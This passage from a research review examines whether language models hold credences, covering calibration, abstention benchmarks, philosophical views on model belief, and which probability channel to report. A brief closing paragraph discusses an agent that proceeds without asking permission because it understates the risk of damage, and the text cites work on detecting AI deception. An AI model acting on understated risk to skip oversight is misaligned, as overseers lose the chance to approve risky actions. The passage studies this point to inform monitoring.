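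The evidence from Pal and colleagues is less clear. In three of four comparisons, models that forecast more accurately also tended to place bets closer to the optimal bets, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.64, but the fourth correlation was only 0.11. With seven models, none of the four correlations is reliably different from zero.

The tasks also differed, which could matter as much as the difference in models. Smolin and Wilder only used thresholds of 1/3 or lower, for decisions about events in the world. In RiskEval, models judged their own answers, and a penalty of 10 or more required confidence above 0.91 to justify answering. Models often state confidence near the top of the scale whether or not their answers are right, so stated confidence is least informative there. GPT-5.6 Terra's good results with low thresholds therefore don't show that it would abstain when the penalty for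 a wrong answer is 100 points.

A broader test suggests that newer models are not reliably better at deciding when to answer. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have declined, for example because of a false premise. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75.0% of the answerable questions, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5. But it declined only 62.4% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 79.6% for GPT-5. Its overall score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to mistakes with worse consequences, was slightly lower, at 0.730 against 0.735. Turning on reasoning made all four models tested this way more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to decline the others.

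The main comparison used only whether each model answered, not a probability from any channel. A model that always acted on its own confidence could still do badly because it failed to notice a false premise. So the result is evidence that capability alone doesn't produce good decisions about when to answer, but not that newer models ignore the probabilities they state.

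## Choosing which probability to treat as the model's credence

A probability can be calibrated, coherent or predictive of decisions without being the model's credence. Philosophers disagree about what makes a number a degree of belief, and about whether language models have degrees of belief at all. Someone who only wants a useful forecast can ignore these questions, but they matter for honesty, because a model can misreport its confidence only if it has any.

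### Whether models have credences that anyone can measure

Keeling and Street ask whether researchers speak literally when they write that a model is 75% confident, whether models have credences at all, and whether the usual methods would detect them.

They conclude that most researchers speak literally when they call a model "75% confident". The phrase can't just be shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not only in claims about which token comes next. Nor does it just mean that the number is useful, because many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence. Lin and colleagues warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, which would not be a problem if researchers wanted only calibrated numbers.

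Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have credences. A model's reports of its own beliefs are weak evidence, because it is trained to imitate people, who talk about their beliefs. Its abilities are better evidence. If a model can navigate an environment it knows only from text, the best explanation might be that it has degrees of confidence about the layout, but it might also be that it has learned patterns of language. Researchers have also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a sentence is true. But a probe would also work if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, and even a belief-like representation might not come in degrees.

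Keeling and Street's objections to the three channels apply even if the model does have credences. A stated probability is a random draw, so whether the model writes the right number depends on chance. Answer frequencies depend on the temperature and top-p chosen by the user, whereas a credence should belong to the model. Setting the temperature to 1 with no top-p cut-off would remove this distortion, but Keeling and Street still see no positive reason to expect the frequencies to match the model's credences. A token probability applies to a piece of text rather than a proposition, so it can't be a credence without a rule that connects the two.

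The objection to stated probabilities is the weakest, since it shows only that a single reply is a noisy measurement. The objection to sampled frequencies is more serious, because a model could give the same answer every time and still be unsure of it.

### Turning "Yes" into a credence

The simplest rule sets the model's credence in a claim equal to the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true. This misses other affirmative replies, such as "Sure". The normalised rule adds them up and rescales, as Li and colleagues did for yes-or-no questions, which leaves out every reply that is neither affirmative nor negative:

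credence = P(affirmative) / (P(affirmative) + P(negative))

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend this rule in *Are language models rational?*, but Keeling and Street reject it. They disagree about replies such as "probably" and "unlikely". Keeling and Street argue that these words express an attitude to the claim just as "yes" does, so ignoring them is arbitrary. But they see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

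Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedges out of their definition of a model's credence. They treat "I am quite sure that it is" as an answer plus a comment on the model's own confidence. A rational model's comments should match its credence, and researchers can test for this match only if they define the credence without using the comments.

Suppose a model gives "Probably" a probability of 0.98, "Yes" 0.019 and "No" 0.001. The normalised rule divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which gives a credence of 0.019 / 0.020 = 0.95, although "Probably" suggests something lower. Hofweber and colleagues could attribute the mismatch to the model, and Keeling and Street could attribute it to the rule. This disagreement matters little when the model rarely answers with hedges such as "Probably".

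Keeling and Street also point out that a model can give different probabilities for the equivalent questions "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Averaging over several wordings would make the result less arbitrary, but they would still want a reason to think the average tracks a credence.

### Likely text or degree of belief

Wagner and Abend object to treating token probabilities as confidence at all. They distinguish between how a text is likely to continue, which answer a model should give, and how likely an event is. Each has its own distribution, so a model can correctly give three different probabilities.

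Hu and Levy, in a 2023 study, expected a perfect model to give the same probabilities whether it was continuing a text or answering a question about the next word. Wagner and Abend reply that even a perfect model would show a difference. Suppose writers continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" 60% of the time, more often than with any other word. A model that simply continues the text should give "are" a probability of 0.6. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should answer "are" with a probability near 1.

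Their argument succeeds for sentences like this one. The 0.6 is at most a credence about how this particular text continues. It is not a credence that "are" is the most likely word, because that should be near 1. Even an instruction such as "Complete this sentence" could change the probability without teaching the model anything new, because it could turn the task from continuing a text into choosing the best answer.

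The argument is less decisive for a yes-or-no question. To be right as often as possible, a model should always answer "Yes" when asked if Fincher directed Fight Club, whether its credence is 0.55, 0.7 or 0.95. If a model had learned to do this perfectly, the normalised rule would give 1 in all three cases, and we could tell only that the credence was above 0.5.

Actual models don't reach this limit. Their token probabilities often separate right answers from wrong ones, so they still carry information about confidence even if the values themselves are wrong. Base models are also an exception, because pretraining rewards them for matching the whole distribution of the training text. If answers to a certain kind of question are usually correct in that text, the probability of "Yes" can be a reasonable estimate of the chance that "yes" is right.

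The same argument applies to answer frequencies. Wagner and Abend imagine two models that both give the economist Mark Bils's date of birth as March 22, 1958, but only one adds that it is not sure. If no other date is more likely, both models should give this date every time. Yona and colleagues had treated hedging as unnecessary when the model generated the hedged answer with high probability. On Wagner and Abend's view, the hedge may be accurate, and the high probability shows only that the model has no better answer.

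### What would make a number a belief

#### Aiming at the truth

Hofweber and colleagues treat a belief as a representation that is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, unlike someone who only imagines it. A base model's internal states exist to predict text, so a false representation is not defective if it improves the predictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, and that norms of coherence don't apply to these models. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can change what the internal states are for, turning them into beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that human raters reward answers that the raters believe to be true.

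A model that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent, according to an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. The table shows the sum of squared errors for the incoherent pair of probabilities from the earlier example (0.70 for a claim and 0.48 for its opposite) and for the repaired pair.

| Probabilities | Error if the claim is true | Error if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 and 0.48 | 0.320 | 0.760 |
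| 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.304 | 0.744 |

The coherent pair is more accurate either way. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be.

This argument is in tension with the normalised rule. Rewarding right answers pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 0 or 1. So the same post-training that gives a model beliefs, according to Hofweber and colleagues, can stop its token probabilities from measuring how strong those beliefs are. Training that rewards accurate stated probabilities would avoid this problem, but it would support treating those stated probabilities, rather than token probabilities, as the model's credence.

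#### Four conditions for an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that we cannot infer what a model represents from its training objective. They point out that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so is useful. A model could likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text.

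They would look for beliefs inside the model. A researcher can get people to reveal their credences by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every activation in an open-weight model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

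- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it obeys the rules of logic and probability, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

No condition is enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences in earlier work, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from above 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were detecting a property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, because other properties, such as being widely believed, can pass the same tests.

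To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher can change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse in the expected way. For example, if shifting the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes a model recommend a newspaper rather than an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the model was probably using that representation.

These conditions are also hard for the channels to meet. Stated probabilities have done well on coherence and use in some models, but they are often far too high. Token probabilities can rank answers well, but they depend heavily on the scoring context, so they are not coherent under rewording.

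#### Predicting what the model does

Smolin and Wilder take their version of interpretationism from Goldstein and Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or intelligence, so very simple creatures could have beliefs.

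A single choice cannot identify a model's credence, because a model that declines a bet may think the event unlikely or may be avoiding risk. Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour. Behaviour can therefore count as evidence for one belief over another only if we assume some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe.

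Under interpretationism, no channel has priority in advance. Writing "70%", answering "Yes" and accepting a bet are all behaviour, and the best account of the model's credence is the one that predicts all of this behaviour.

Two models can give the same probability now but hold different beliefs, which would lead them to respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both give a 0.7 probability that a machine will pass its next test, and then see it fail six times in a row. If the first model's belief carries the weight of 4 earlier observations, its probability should fall to (4 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.28. If the second model's belief carries the weight of 54, its probability should fall only to (54 × 0.7) / 60 = 0.63. A single reading from any channel would miss this difference. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that the weight can depend on the question. When open-weight models read a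 rate in the prompt, the rate had the weight of 54 observations under one question, but no evidence moved the models' probability under another question with the same correct answer.

### Four positions

#### One channel is the credence

The normalised rule is the most developed version of this position. It applies to any claim and needs no theory about what happens inside the model. Incoherent results do not refute it, because Hofweber and colleagues deliberately do not require credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1. A model whose credences don't sum to 1 still has credences, though irrational ones, just as a person can.

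A harder problem is that a small change to the prompt can greatly change the probability without giving the model any evidence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes models' beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals, so the probability could be changing because the beliefs really are this unstable. That explanation would defend stated probabilities equally well and gives no reason to prefer one channel over another. Hofweber and colleagues also limit their rule to models that can't lie. If a model answers "No" to a claim it believes, the rule assigns it a low credence in that claim.

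#### A hidden state is the credence

On this position, the model has a credence that each channel measures with error. The randomness of stated probabilities is then no more of a problem than the randomness of any other measurement. The best evidence is Smolin and Wilder's finding that one inferred number can predict many of a strong model's reports and decisions.

Random error can't fully explain the differences between channels, though. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found a correlation of 0.63 between two ratings of the same answer. If each rating were the hidden credence plus random error, and token probabilities measured that credence perfectly, stated and token probabilities would correlate at √0.63, or about 0.79. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 across items. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the gap between 0.79 and 0.135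 is large enough to suggest that the channels also have systematic errors or measure different things.

Critics can also object that the inferred number may be only a statistical summary that matches nothing inside the model. An interpretationist would reply that belief requires only good predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein would want to find an internal representation of the number, though they accept that there may not be one.

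#### The channels answer different questions

Wagner and Abend's distinctions support this position. In the Canberra example, the token-level and sampled probabilities concern what the model would write, while the stated probability concerns whether the answer is right. The three numbers therefore don't conflict, and nobody needs to choose between them.

However, this position can't explain conflicts within a channel, such as when a model states 35% for an event and 88% for its opposite. It also can't explain why a model that states 0.5 for heads gives heads every time when asked for a random flip. The best reply is that the position only has to separate apparent conflicts from real ones. Under the hidden-state position, readings that concern the same claim can then count as measurements of one credence. The two positions are therefore compatible, and together they fit the evidence better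 than the view that one channel is the credence.

#### There is no credence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give an argument that would support this position. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the speaker's intention determines which. They argue that meaning depends on intention in this way throughout language, and that models lack the necessary intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "95%" has not stated a probability. The normalised rule would also fail, because it depends on "Yes" meaning yes.

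The claim that models lack such attitudes is the more disputed part of the argument. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that models meet key conditions for representation from several philosophical theories. Interpretationists would also say that whether a model has intentions, like whether it has beliefs, depends on whether attributing them to it predicts its behaviour.

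Incoherence alone is a poor reason to deny that models have credences. As a speaker points out in the satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), people's stated probabilities often violate the axioms of probability too.

Even if a model has no credences, its probabilities can be useful. Hofweber and colleagues note that people can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow has no knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye likewise accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's outputs.

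### Who would hold the credence

If there is a credence, it could belong to the model's weights (which all its conversations share), to one conversation, or to a persona (a character the model adopts). Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity that is tied to the memory of one conversation and has "quasi-beliefs". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, take seriously this kind of view and two others, which identify the mind with a persona within one such entity or with a persona of the model as a whole.

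The choice affects what an average means. Take the earlier example of ten chains of reasoning with an average probability of 0.70 for "Yes". If each conversation has its own credence, the credence in "Yes" is close to 1 in seven conversations and close to 0 in the other three, and it is not 0.70 in any of them. If the credence belongs to the weights, 0.70 could be the model's credence before it starts to reason. Smolin and Wilder found that shared reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in stated probabilities, which suggests that both the conversation and the weights matter.

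Personas complicate comparisons between base and post-trained models. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which pretraining teaches a model many personas and post-training selects one, the "Assistant", with its own beliefs. If that is right, the base model's probabilities may come from a mixture of personas and the post-trained model's from only one, and a difference in calibration would then partly reflect the different beliefs of those personas.

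A prompt can also assign a role. If a model answers as a medieval astronomer and states a 99% probability that the sun circles the earth, that number is weak evidence of what the Assistant would state. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on Chalmers's distinction between merely playing a role and realising it, in which case the role's beliefs would have become the model's own. Researchers who compare stated, token-level and sampled probabilities should therefore keep the role and any earlier reasoning the same, or state which of these they average over.

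### Which probability to report

The best channel to report depends on the purpose, and each one needs its own check.

| Purpose | Probability to report | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting an event | Stated probability, averaged over replies with separate reasoning | Brier score on events after the model's training data ends, compared with always forecasting the base rate |
| Flagging wrong answers | Token probability of the answer; if unavailable, the average of stated confidence and agreement between replies | AUROC, and the error rate at the chosen threshold, on marked answers from the same task |
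| Simulating a population | Stated distribution, with software making any draws | Total variation distance from survey results that the model can't have seen |
| Predicting an agent's choices | Stated probability from the same context as the choice | Accuracy on new choices with the same stakes |

Wagner and Abend show why a stated probability is the better target for forecasts. For answer frequencies to match the chance of an event, the model must estimate the probability correctly and also choose its answers in proportion to it, which makes its predictions less accurate. A stated probability requires only the correct estimate. Wagner and Abend admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but argue that better training could fix this. They also suggest having the language model build a formal model of the problem, such as a network of linked probabilities, instead of stating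 a number directly.

Calibration alone isn't enough to judge forecasts, since a model that always states the base rate is calibrated. A useful forecaster needs a lower Brier score than that model, whose score is 0.21 if the event happens 30% of the time. Asking about the opposite event as well is an easy way to catch incoherent forecasts before the outcome is known.

A score can flag wrong answers without being a credence, as long as it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Both the score and its threshold should be based on the prompt that produced the answer, as Kim and Kang advise. When a model reasons before answering, its final token probabilities miss the uncertainty in the reasoning, so the combined score from several replies is safer.

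Wagner and Abend illustrate the case of populations with a 2022 survey of American adults, in which about 80% said that the earth is round, 10% that it is flat and 10% that they were not sure. A model that samples its own answers from these shares would tell one user in ten that the earth is flat, whereas a model that describes the shares gives every user the same information. In either case, the 10% is the share of respondents who said the earth is flat and should not be read as the probability that it is. If a study needs individual simulated respondents, software can draw them from the described shares, and the researcher should check that differences between groups match those in real surveys.

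A probability used to predict an agent's choices doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose an agent has asked for permission in past tasks whenever it stated a chance of damage above about 5%. If it now states 2%, it will probably go ahead, even if the true chance is 20%. The stated probability should come from the same reasoning as the choice. When the choice is whether to answer a question, the token probability of the answer can improve the prediction. A threshold that fits low-stakes choices may not hold when a mistake would be much more serious, since many models hardly changed their behaviour when the penalty for a wrong answer rose.
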